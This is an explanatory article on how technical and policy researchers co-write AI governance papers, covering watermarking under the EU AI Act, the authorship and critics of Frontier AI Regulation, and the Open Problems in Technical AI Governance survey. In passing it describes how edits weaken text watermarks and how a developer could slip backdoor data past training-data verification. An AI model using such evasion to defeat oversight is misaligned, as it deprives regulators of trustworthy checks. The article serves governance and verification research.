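# Co-authorship of AI governance papers by technical and policy researchers

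## What these papers are and why they have authors from several fields

Papers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) often list computer scientists alongside lawyers, political scientists, economists and think-tank staff as authors. AI governance means the rules, institutions and processes through which people make and enforce decisions about AI. A joint paper in this field has at least one technical author and at least one from law, policy or the social sciences. The group may be three colleagues at one university or several dozen people across companies, universities and think tanks. Two of the best known joint papers are *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 others, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel, Bucknall and 31 others.

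A technical researcher here is someone trained in computer science, engineering or mathematics who publishes mainly in those fields. A policy researcher works on rules and institutions, whether in a law school, a social science department, a think tank or a government. Many authors fit both descriptions, and the employers given in the byline (the list of authors in the order printed) are a poor guide to who is which. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, appears on *Frontier AI Regulation* with four affiliations, among them OpenAI and the Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for machine learning. Authors also change employers. Miles Brundage was lead author (the person who directs a paper and does most of the writing) of large joint papers in 2018, 2020 and 2026, when he was at Oxford, OpenAI and AVERI respectively. AVERI is a non-profit whose founding he describes in *The Launch of AVERI*.

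Some work also falls between the two groups. Reuel and colleagues call it technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools that help govern AI, such as a way to verify what data a developer used to train a model.

### Watermarking: a question neither side can answer alone

Lawmakers have come to favor watermarking AI-generated content. A watermark is a signal in an image, recording or text that people cannot perceive but a detector program can find. Reuel and colleagues use watermarking in their introduction as an example of policy outpacing technology, because nobody knew whether the available methods would achieve what policymakers wanted.

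Text watermarking works roughly as follows. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually several tokens would be suitable. The provider uses a secret key to make the model favor some of them over others. No single word reveals the watermark, but over a long passage these preferences form a statistical pattern that anyone with the key can test for.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. A lawyer can explain who owes this duty and from when, but the statute provides no way to determine whether a given watermark is robust.

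In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) calculated how much a text's mark weakens when someone edits the text without knowing the key. Suppose the software computes each tilt from the key and the *h* tokens just before it, and the editor replaces each token with probability δ. A tilt still counts as evidence only if its own token and the *h* before it are unchanged, which happens with probability ρ = (1 − δ)^(*h*+1). Because the detector cannot distinguish surviving tilts from spoiled ones, it averages over all of them, so the signal is multiplied by ρ and the amount of text needed for the same confidence by 1/ρ². With *h* = 4, the window Google's SynthID-Text generally uses, changing one token in ten leaves 59 per cent of the signal, and the detector needs almost three times as much text. Changing one token in five means it needs more than nine times as much.

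That applies to ordinary editing. For deliberate removal, Delbianco and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that no scheme can be safe in general against an efficient attacker who can alter a text in small steps and check that its quality has not dropped.

None of this establishes whether a provider has broken the law. The Act allows for cost and the state of the art, so a fragile mark may be lawful. The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice became final in June 2026. According to *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, its drafters accepted that no single technique meets all four requirements, and they ask signatories for at least two layers of marking where necessary. Free-form text needs only one watermark, which signatories must apply to texts longer than 200 tokens. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues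 found that text of about that length may be too short to support a firm conclusion about its origin once someone has edited it. A provider can therefore follow the Code and still release text whose origin nobody can establish.

Someone still has to set the numerical thresholds for watermarks. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) points out that no layer of the European rules defines robustness quantitatively, so regulators cannot verify compliance and a firm can install a weak mark while citing the statute. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) adds that Article 50 requires neither a shared test nor an audit independent of the vendor. At least one paper, *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025), tries to give the Act's four adjectives a technical meaning, though it leaves the evaluation of interoperability to later work. A computer scientist can say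 which error rates are attainable at which length of text. But how often a detector should be allowed to wrongly attribute a person's own writing to a machine is a question about procedure and rights, because the answer depends on what happens to people after such a finding.

### Four types of joint paper

A regulation proposal sets out rules or institutions that a government could adopt. The standard example is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which covers frontier AI, meaning highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous to public safety. More recently, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, calls for outside auditors to check developers' safety claims with access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance. It recommends the first as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and concedes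 that the third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Policy researchers alone could have proposed the same four levels, but they would have had trouble judging which ones were feasible.

A survey of open problems lists what nobody yet knows how to do and directs researchers towards it. Examples include the 2024 survey of technical AI governance and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, which covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place the approach in a tradition that includes the mathematician David Hilbert's problems of 1900. They went through each stage of risk management and sorted the difficulties by cause: scientists disagree, AI developers' habits clash with established risk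 management, or organisations fail to do what everyone agrees they should. Sorting problems this way requires people who know the state of the science and people who know the international standards for risk management. The authors deliberately propose no solutions, which probably makes such a paper easier to sign than a proposal.

The third type is the expert assessment, which governments commission. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ziosi and colleagues cite it as work that maps existing consensus on risks and practices, which is roughly the opposite of their own task. The closest model outside AI is the climate report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on thousands of scientists. An assessment has an audience in government from the start, while researchers who write a proposal or a survey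 choose their own subject and have to find that audience themselves.

Small teams write the fourth type of paper, which combines legal and technical analysis. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) is by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, who all work at Maastricht University's Law and Tech Lab. They first read Article 50 and described four ways in which companies deploy image generators, with the duties that follow in each. They then tested 50 widely used systems and found that only 38 per cent had adequate watermarking and 8 per cent adequate labelling of deep fakes. The labelling figure depends on the team's reading of the Act as requiring a visible label in the image itself, so a notice beside the image in an app would not count. A looser reading could have produced a higher figure. The duties did not yet apply, so the figures describe practice at the time,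 not compliance. The paper by Delbianco and colleagues, from departments of economics and law and an institute of mathematics, also belongs to this type.

### The large papers since 2018

Large joint papers predate the chatbots that made AI regulation a common topic. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had 26 authors from universities, OpenAI, the security company Endgame, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several think tanks. It began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics briefed one another and discussed scenarios and defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to further experts. The paper's first recommendation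 was that policymakers should collaborate closely with technical researchers.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, followed two years later. It also grew out of a workshop, held in San Francisco in April 2019, but only 14 of the workshop's 35 attendees are among the paper's 59 authors. The organisers recruited others after the first round of drafting to fill gaps in expertise. Specialists drafted the subsections they knew about, and the paper covers topics from secure chips to antitrust law, which has its own appendix.

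| Date | Joint paper | Number of authors |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Brundage and colleagues, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | 26 |
| April 2020 | Brundage and colleagues, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | 59 |
| 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation* | 24 |
| 2024 | Reuel and colleagues, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* | 33 |
| September 2025 | Casper and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* | 21 |
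| January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing* | 48 |
| February 2026 | Ziosi and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* | 29 |

The author lists have not grown steadily longer. The longest is from 2020, and the two longest have the same lead author, so their length may reflect one organiser's method as much as the breadth of the subject. Seven well-known papers would be weak evidence of a trend anyway.

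### Reasons to write together, and the costs

Researchers have studied co-authorship more in law than in AI governance. *The Small and Diversifying Network of Legal Scholars*, a study of authors in American law reviews between 1980 and 2020, summarises the motives that the law professors Tom Ginsburg and Thomas Miles identified for co-authorship among legal scholars. Two scholars with different skills can write something that neither could write alone. Even two with the same skills can save time by dividing the work. Each also publishes more, and in areas beyond their own specialty, which tends to raise their standing. Combining different skills ought to matter more when one author can derive an error bound and the other can interpret a statute, as in the watermarking papers.

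In *Megapapers and How to Write Them*, Brundage gives further reasons for writing in large groups. He uses "megapaper" for a work with roughly 20 or more authors from at least 15 institutions, ten disciplines and more than one sector. He thinks such a paper brings together knowledge that normally stays inside separate fields and gives newcomers one place to start. A long and varied author list also signals that busy people found a new subject worth their time, which can attract others to it. Some authors want a publication for their career, others want to pull the text towards their own opinion or lend their name to a cause, and a few want an excuse to work with someone. Brundage has spent thousands of hours on these papers and admits some bias in their favour. His account rests on that experience and does not compare large papers with small ones.

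*The Small and Diversifying Network of Legal Scholars* lists the difficulties of co-authorship as agreeing on substance, style, timing and credit. All four are visible in the large AI papers. The 2020 group, for example, set out to write about trust in AI development. After comments from outside reviewers, they narrowed the subject in stages to claims that others can verify, because their expertise did not cover the whole subject. Brundage and colleagues report that even then it was difficult to ensure that every author fully supported all of the content. They included a no-endorsement clause, which states that being listed as an author does not mean agreeing with everything in the text. The 2023, 2024 and 2026 papers in the table have similar clauses. The clause makes it easier for people to sign, but it also makes the long byline a weaker signal, because readers cannot tell which of the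 59 people support a particular recommendation.

When a dozen people write separate sections, the paper reads like an edited volume unless one or two people regularly rework the whole, which Brundage considers indispensable. Both early papers appeared about a year after their workshops, and authors at companies or in government may have to wait for their employer to approve policy recommendations. With so many authors, each gets little credit, and universities seldom reward the work of holding the project together, which is mostly management.

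## Writing a regulation proposal with two dozen authors

Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation* on 6 July 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The 24 authors did very unequal amounts of work. According to a note under the byline, Markus Anderljung, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe wrote, did research, convened the group and set the paper's direction. Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and Jess Whittlestone also convened the group and set the direction, but contributed to the text by editing and giving detailed input. The other 18 contributed "substantive ideas and/or work", which could mean writing, research, detailed feedback or taking part in a workshop on a draft.

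Brundage's 2018 and 2020 groups held their workshops before anyone had written a draft. Here the participants met to discuss an existing draft, so the leading authors had presumably already settled the question and the structure. Someone who comments on a draft can get a sentence softened or a caveat added, but can seldom change what the paper is about. The difference between an author and a helper was also slight, since the acknowledgements thank another 35 people for feedback and input.

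| First employer in the byline | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Leung, O'Keefe and Brundage (OpenAI); Barnhart and Ho (Google DeepMind); Horvitz (Microsoft); Hooker (Cohere For AI) | 7 |
| Think tanks and other non-profits | Anderljung, Schuett and Trager (Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI); Korinek (Brookings Institution); Whittlestone (Centre for Long-Term Resilience); Fist (Center for a New American Security); Cass-Beggs (Centre for International Governance Innovation); Chang (Andrew W. Marshall Foundation); Siddarth (Collective Intelligence Project) | 9 |
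| Universities | Avin (Cambridge); Bullock (Washington); Collins and Shavit (Harvard); Hadfield and Kolt (Toronto) | 6 |
| Law firm | Hayes and Wolf (Akin Gump) | 2 |

The table undercounts authors with working ties to AI companies. Hadfield lists OpenAI as her last affiliation, and Shavit did his share of the work as an OpenAI contractor. Counting them, nine of the 24 had such ties, five of them to OpenAI.

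Judging by what they studied and mainly publish, only three of the authors are clearly technical researchers: Eric Horvitz, Sara Hooker and Yonadav Shavit, all computer scientists. A looser count would add people like Tim Fist, who trained as an engineer and moved into policy. At least five are lawyers (O'Keefe, Hadfield, Kolt, Schuett and Wolf). Korinek is an economist, and Barnhart and Trager are political scientists.

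All three computer scientists are among the 18. The company employees at the top of the byline worked on policy. Leung led OpenAI's governance work, and GovAI's *Webinar*, the page for a public discussion of the paper, lists O'Keefe as a Governance Research Scientist. So policy researchers directed this paper and, as far as the note shows, did most of the writing, with technical researchers as contributors and advisers.

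### Which parts needed engineers and which needed lawyers

Anderljung and colleagues base the legal design of their proposal on three technical claims. Developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. They cannot reliably stop people from misusing it after release. Models also spread, because others copy, steal or reproduce them.

A model's average error on its training task falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but its performance on a particular task, such as unscrambling words, can improve suddenly. Some researchers dispute how real these jumps are, and an appendix discusses their objections. Users also find new abilities after release, for instance by telling a model to reason step by step. A regulator who tests a model only at release may therefore approve something that is more capable a year later, so the authors want developers to repeat a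 light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months.

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights (the trained parameters) of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. If someone can steal a model before its developer releases it, a rule that begins at release comes too late. The authors therefore argue that a licence to release a model may not be enough and that governments might also have to license its development.

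The resulting regime has three building blocks. Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety standards. Regulators would gain visibility into development through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To secure compliance, governments could use voluntary certification, empower an authority to fine companies or bar them from the market, or, at the strictest, require licences. The paper also proposes four initial standards. Developers should assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, match its release to the assessed risk, and monitor it afterwards.

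Much of the compliance chapter is lawyers' work. A licence to release a model has an obvious precedent in the approval of medicines. Licensing development is harder to justify, since governments seldom make researchers ask permission, but the authors found American examples. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing them. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. The footnotes detail the powers of financial supervisors in Europe and the United States, citing individual articles of the directives.

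An appendix on how a law might define frontier AI draws on both technical and policy knowledge. A company has to be able to tell before it starts training whether the law covers its model. A definition based on "dangerous capabilities" wouldn't allow this, since nobody can measure them until the model exists. The amount of computation is known in advance, so the authors consider a threshold of, for example, 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which was probably more than anyone had yet used to train a model. A developer who can afford that much computation can also afford the lawyers and auditors needed to comply.

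The technical objection is that algorithms improve. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given ability, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations can do what used to take 10²⁶, and it falls outside the law. The paper suggests a threshold that declines as models do better on standard tests. Because someone could take a freely available model just below the threshold and train it further, the paper also proposes minimal requirements for releasing models up to one or two orders of magnitude smaller. In the end it recommends no definition. The contribution note does not match sections to people, so nobody outside the group can tell who worked out which part of this argument.

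### What the search for agreement did to the text

The authors agree that self-regulation would not be enough, but they mostly describe options for what governments should do instead. They write that licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", and only where other approaches look inadequate. They decline to say which agency should be in charge. Near the end, they set out their uncertainties and disagreements. For example, some would have defined frontier AI as development that pushes beyond existing capabilities, whether or not anyone can show a danger.

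A critic on the forum LessWrong, where many people worry about AI catastrophe, welcomed the paper but found it unambitious. The critic wrote that it suggested licensing only halfheartedly and left out government oversight of training and rules for when a developer must stop. The critic also objected that fines and public shaming come after a violation, when a single violation might already have killed everyone. The critic knew that several authors took that possibility seriously and could not understand why they had toned it down.

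Justin Bullock, one of the 18, replied for himself. He agreed that the tools were not ambitious but said ambition had never been the goal. A varied group had looked for useful next steps they could all support, and he thought it significant that they had found some. He also objected that the paper does mention oversight of development, in its discussion of licensing, and that no regulator gets perfect compliance. The critic answered that the passage on oversight is about keeping regulators informed and gives them no power to stop a training run that breaks the rules, and Bullock called that fair.

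He may have conceded too much. Elsewhere in the paper, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators could inspect sites, order audits and revoke licences, and that a developer who cannot contain a model's severe risks should not release it and should consider deleting it. But these are options and suggested standards, and none specifies when a company must stop training. One footnote even supports the critic's case, since it cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the paper does not recommend the pause.

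The critic had expected more because other groups had achieved more, both in this same survey and in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind. That paper had 21 authors, and several of them, including Leung, Whittlestone and Anderljung, signed both papers, so the number of authors alone cannot explain the difference. Bullock has a better explanation, which is that the evaluation paper was mostly about what companies should do, while his group asked what governments should make them do. Similarly, experts who agreed in the survey that a practice was good were not agreeing that the state should enforce it.

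Still, Bullock's point that agreement was an achievement should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a federal licensing scheme in May 2023, according to AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. So OpenAI's employees put their names to a proposal more cautious than what their chief executive had already publicly requested. Neither Bullock nor Anderljung has said who in the group wanted the caution.

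In the same exchange, Anderljung acknowledged that writing with many co-authors on a contentious subject will often weaken the recommendations, but he thought a broad coalition was worth it. He himself thought "the more intense versions" of the paper's proposals would be needed, which might, for example, require cloud providers to check that customers who buy a lot of computing power hold a licence.

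Other authors also published their own positions. In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, Whittlestone expected that some form of licensing would be necessary. She wanted to combine it with competition rules, and with liability for some harms even when a company had met its licence conditions. A week after the joint paper, Avin (2023) drew up a regulatory scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* to "help make sense of my own position".

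In January 2024 Anderljung and Korinek returned to the subject as a pair in the online magazine Lawfare. They wanted a new federal regulator, perhaps inside the Department of Commerce, and thought companies might have to prove to it that their riskiest systems were safe enough. The group of 24 had written of licensing "or" an authority that punishes violations, while the pair joined the two with "and". The six months between the texts included an American executive order and a crisis on OpenAI's board, so the smaller number of authors explains only part of the change.

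### Company employees among the authors

Two of the three people credited with writing the paper worked for OpenAI, and half of the six leading authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The proposed rules would apply to these companies first. Within days, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that many of the authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors.

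Anderljung, Schuett and Trager anticipated this criticism in GovAI's summary of the paper. They wrote that company staff bring special expertise and that their involvement naturally raises fears of bias. They called this suspicion "healthy" and asked readers to examine the arguments and disagree in public. That is candid, but it leaves readers to check the arguments themselves. Whittlestone went further, writing that industry has "a clear conflict of interest" over the details of regulation. She wanted detailed input from academia and civil society before any government acted on the proposals, and the joint paper makes the same recommendation.

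In the LessWrong exchange, Anderljung argued in defence that loud calls for regulation from industry can backfire because people suspect ulterior motives. A broad coalition avoids that problem, but it also means that people at universities and think tanks lend their credibility to a text that company employees helped to write. The paper's no-endorsement clause covers the authors' employers, but OpenAI put the paper on its website as a publication, which the LessWrong critic took as a partial endorsement.

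Readers cannot tell from the final text whether it was skewed in the companies' favor, because the companies could benefit from either a strict licensing system, which would burden their smaller rivals, or a weak one, which would spare the companies themselves. Some passages do go against large firms' interests by calling for subsidies for smaller developers, a blanket exemption for models below a computing threshold, and action against abuses of market dominance. But a company can also gain by influencing which problems regulators take up, and a paper about future dangers to public safety draws attention away from harms that existing products already cause. The authors say only that those harms need urgent attention too.

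*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later study from the AI Accountability Lab, identifies 27 patterns by which public bodies come to serve companies and looks for them in 100 articles. Its evidence is about the industry's influence on AI policy in general and does not show what happened in this group.

### Two sets of critics

Howard's disagreement was too deep for a paragraph on uncertainties, so he published a separate response on 10 July 2023, four days after the paper. He could respond so quickly because the authors had helped him. Leung and Anderljung had agreed to a "red team" review, in which an outsider deliberately looks for weaknesses, and had given him versions before publication. Shavit then helped Howard strengthen the case against Shavit's own paper. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges Howard, and that summer he debated it with Anderljung and O'Keefe in the GovAI webinar.

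Howard argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model from the public and offer a restricted service. Those who have the full model hold far more power than everyone else, and the gap grows as models improve. Others will try to steal the weights or take over the institutions that control them. In his view, licensing is unnecessary if AI's capabilities stay modest and hands power to a few companies if AI becomes very powerful. He preferred to regulate risky uses, require disclosure, protect sensitive infrastructure and support open models.

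Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licensing could centralise power, and they propose competition policy and wide access to low-risk systems as remedies. These would help a start-up compete with a monopolist, but they would do little about the gap that worried Howard, between people who hold the most capable model and people who may only send it questions.

Howard was less convincing when he wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because only use causes harm. Companies use their models internally before releasing them, and a model can be stolen before its release. He also claimed that only global surveillance of computers and the bombing of data centres could enforce the kind of safety the paper proposes. The paper calls for neither. It assumes that only a few well-funded developers can train frontier models, and it concedes that a different approach would be needed if millions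 could.

The more technical critique came from another joint paper, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024). It had eleven authors, most of them at Stanford. Neel Guha was studying for a law degree and a doctorate in computer science at the same time, and at least three others were computer scientists. None listed a job at an AI company. One author, Rishi Bommasani, had also given feedback on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

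Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, asking of each whether engineers agree on how to do it and whether a government agency could run it. They found registration doubtful because the criteria for who must register may not track risk, and an agency could face too many registrations and too much evasion. Licensing has the further difficulty that an examiner needs standards for a model that people will use in countless ways. According to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Stanford HAI's summary of the article, setting up the necessary agency and standards would take months or years, and the burden could drive out smaller developers and impede safety research.

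Their example is biological weapons. A 2023 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had alarmed the press by reporting that chatbots could help students plan a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that governments might do better to control laboratories and suppliers. Their finding applies to the chatbots of 2023 and is poor evidence about later models. Anderljung and colleagues share the principle behind it, since they count a capability as dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could do without the model. They also wanted companies that synthesise DNA to screen orders.

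Anderljung and colleagues had conceded much of the critique in advance: that no good definition existed, that evaluation methods were immature and that regulators lacked expertise. They argued that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action", while Guha and colleagues saw the same problems as a reason not to rush.

Bullock's group looked for steps that a broad coalition would endorse, whereas Guha and colleagues explicitly set political feasibility aside and asked what would work. They open their article by complaining that computer scientists propose things that may be illegal and lawyers things that may be impossible. A group with both kinds of author should catch both mistakes, but two such groups still disagreed about licensing.

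### What became law by late 2026

The term "frontier AI" caught on first. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 28 governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The British government's definition, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) quotes it, covers general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and does not mention dangerous capabilities. This is close to the meaning that only some of the 24 authors had preferred.

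The proposals on visibility did best. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Anderljung and Korinek, companies had to disclose their development plans, their protection against theft and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The paper used the same threshold, but officials may not have taken it from there, since anyone who wanted a round figure just above every existing model would have chosen the same one. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

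Other jurisdictions kept the idea. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, duties similar to the paper's initial safety standards. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and protects whistleblowers. New York has passed the RAISE Act. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), both state laws impose transparency and safety obligations on frontier developers, while the Trump administration has tried to pre-empt state regulation of AI. An early version of the New York bill, described by the legal think tank LawAI, would have required developers who spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take appropriate safeguards,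 and let the state's attorney general sue those who did not. Registration has made less progress. Hadfield, one of the 24, was still arguing for it three years later in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), which proposes registers for frontier models and for autonomous AI agents.

The computing threshold has held up better in law than as an idea. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that nearly every major regulation assumes models improve mainly through ever larger initial training runs, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating large developers as companies, for example once their annual spending on AI research passes a certain amount. Anderljung and colleagues had allowed for this in a footnote, noting that a licence could apply to either an activity or an entity.

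None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a model. In the United States, courts could also strike down such a requirement. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that constitutional and administrative law constrain model licensing, although the First Amendment's protection of speech does not rule it out.

TNW's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that in 2026 US officials restricted or delayed Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because they feared cyberattacks. During the same five weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for regulating frontier AI. Critics again raised old objections to regulation. TNW cites some who fear that the rules would entrench the largest companies. AEI, attacking a White House plan to vet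 models before release, argues that established firms can absorb the cost of approval far more easily than start-ups can, and that a certificate would offer at most a false sense of security.

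## Dividing the work in surveys and expert assessments

A regulation proposal is hard to divide among authors because its parts depend on one another. In a licensing scheme like the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the computing threshold determines which companies need a licence, and therefore what the scheme costs and how much work it gives a regulator. Anyone who moves the threshold has to revisit the other chapters. The sections of a survey of open problems depend less on one another. A hardware specialist's claim that nobody can yet prove where an exported chip is doesn't depend on what a colleague writes about chatbot logs.

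### A grid with room for specialists

Anka Reuel of Stanford and Ben Bucknall of Oxford, listed in random order, led *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. The paper sorts problems along two dimensions, capacities and targets. Capacities are things that people must be able to do to govern AI. Assessment is evaluating what a system can do and its effects. Access is being able to use and inspect systems and data. Verification is checking a specific claim about a system, and security is protecting its components from theft, tampering and misuse. Targets are the parts of an AI system that these capacities are applied to. The table gives one problem for each combination of capacity and target.

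| | Data | Computing power | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find problematic material in a huge dataset | Tell AI training from other computing jobs | Make tests of models reliable | Measure effects on users and society |
| Access | Let outsiders study a dataset without breaching privacy | Share public computing power fairly | Give auditors enough access to a model | Open user logs to researchers |
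| Verification | Prove which data trained a model | Prove where a chip is | Prove that a model has a stated property | Prove that an audit's result is genuine |
| Security | Stop users from extracting training data | Make chips resistant to tampering | Prevent theft of a model | Detect attacks on a system in use |

Two more capacities apply to all four targets at once. Operationalisation turns legal and ethical goals into technical procedures or standards, and ecosystem monitoring tracks how the AI industry and its effects develop. The paper has 38 problem areas, 32 of them inside the grid.

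Every area follows the same template. A passage headed "Motivation" explains what a regulator, auditor or developer could do if the problem were solved. A list of open problems follows, with references to the best attempts so far. Each group of problems opens with a box of example research questions. A specialist can fill in this template without having read the other areas, but has to name a use in governance to write the motivation.

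Reuel and colleagues do not say who wrote each cell, but their citations suggest that people contributed on their own subjects. The cell on chip location proposes timing a chip's replies to a network of trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near. The references for this idea include work by Onni Aarne, one of the 33 co-authors. The discussion of test questions that leak into training data describes co-author Paul-Andrei Bricman's method for publishing a test without revealing its answers. The paper also cites Andrew Trask's work on secure audits under access to models, and work by Lennart Heim under the classification of computing jobs.

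This arrangement produces up-to-date entries, but researchers describing the gaps in their own field will tend to choose ones they are equipped to fill. This bias matters because the paper lists research funders among its intended readers.

### From a legal duty to a research question

The cell on verifying training data begins with data protection law. A regulator may suspect that a developer trained a model on personal data it had no right to use. Even if inspectors find nothing forbidden in the dataset the developer hands over, the developer may have trained the model on a different one. The regulator therefore needs evidence, after training, that links the model to the dataset.

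Computer scientists can state that need precisely. A prover has to convince a verifier that the model's weights *W\** are the result of training on the data *D\**. Choi and colleagues set out the problem in this form in 2023, building on work by Yonadav Shavit, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. They also proposed a protocol, and Reuel and colleagues list its weaknesses. A developer could still slip in the small amount of harmful data needed to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). The protocol also fails when nobody knows all the data before training starts, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. And it requires the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code, which few companies would willingly do.

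Another approach, the membership inference attack, needs no cooperation from the developer. Someone queries the finished model and estimates from its responses whether a particular text was in the training data. This can work because a model's predictions are often unusually confident on text it was trained on. Reuel and colleagues say elsewhere in the survey that such methods are not yet robust.

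The cell lists four research questions based on these difficulties. One is how to make membership inference work on a large scale for outsiders who cannot see inside the model. Another concerns the opposite claim, that a developer did not use a given dataset. A third is how to formalise a check that a developer used licensed data correctly. This again depends on lawyers, since a program can only check for correct use once somebody has said what the licence permits. The neighbouring cell on problematic data has the same difficulty, because someone must decide how similar two texts must be to infringe copyright.

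So even a self-contained cell may need both technical and policy authors. But two or three people can settle its wording without the other thirty having to agree on what counts as infringement.

### How the authors built the grid

Reuel and colleagues describe their method in an appendix. They first searched Google Scholar and SSRN, a repository for social science and law papers, for titles and abstracts that combined "technical" with terms for AI and its governance or regulation. When they found nothing, they searched for the goals and difficulties of AI governance in general, compared what regulators wanted with what engineers could do, and wrote a list of candidate capacities and problems.

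At this stage the list had only one dimension. Five experts on AI and governance looked for faults in it, and their feedback led the authors to add the targets, adapted from earlier work by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. More than 30 people, some of them authors and the rest outside experts, then took part in rounds of interviews and focus groups. They asked whether each category was distinct and whether any problem was missing. Whenever the authors added a capacity, they searched the literature again and asked for more comments.

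With 33 authors and "over 30" participants, many of the people who checked the grid must also have been writing it. The last check compared the grid with eight earlier classifications of AI risks and governance problems. The authors concluded that the grid had a place for every major challenge in them that could have a technical component. This is a lenient test, because the authors themselves judged which challenges qualified. They admit that there is no ground truth for validating the result, and that the capacities overlap and do not cover everything.

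A grid used to divide work has to make clear to contributors where a paragraph belongs, but it does not have to be the only correct grid. The columns probably helped more with this than the rows, because a chip designer can immediately tell which column is theirs.

### A reading table for engineers and a brief for officials

Reuel and colleagues do not expect people to read all 38 areas, so a table near the beginning lists problems by the reader's background. The seven backgrounds are machine learning theory, applied machine learning, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware engineering, software engineering, and mathematics and statistics. The table lists the verification of training data under machine learning theory and cryptography, for example, and the location of chips under hardware engineering.

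The table has no row for lawyers or social scientists, which fits the paper's aim of recruiting technical researchers. One odd result is that it lists only applied machine learning researchers for translating governance goals into policies and regulatory requirements, probably the one of the 38 areas with the most work for a lawyer. Supply chain mapping and the evaluation of AI agents do not appear in the table.

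An appendix contains a two-page policy brief for officials. It leaves out the research questions and gives four conclusions: current evaluations of AI systems lack robustness and validity; hardware mechanisms could help with privacy and with checks on computing use, but remain largely unproven; better infrastructure, for example for analysing training datasets, would help outside researchers; and monitoring of the AI industry has already been useful to policymakers. The brief recommends funding for technical AI governance, close collaboration between policymakers and technical experts, in-house research at government bodies such as AI safety institutes, and more attention to the field at summits and in international reports.

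### Taking no position on the aims

Reuel and colleagues look for technical gaps in existing and proposed rules but decline to say whether those rules are desirable or would work. They also do not claim that the problems they list are solvable.

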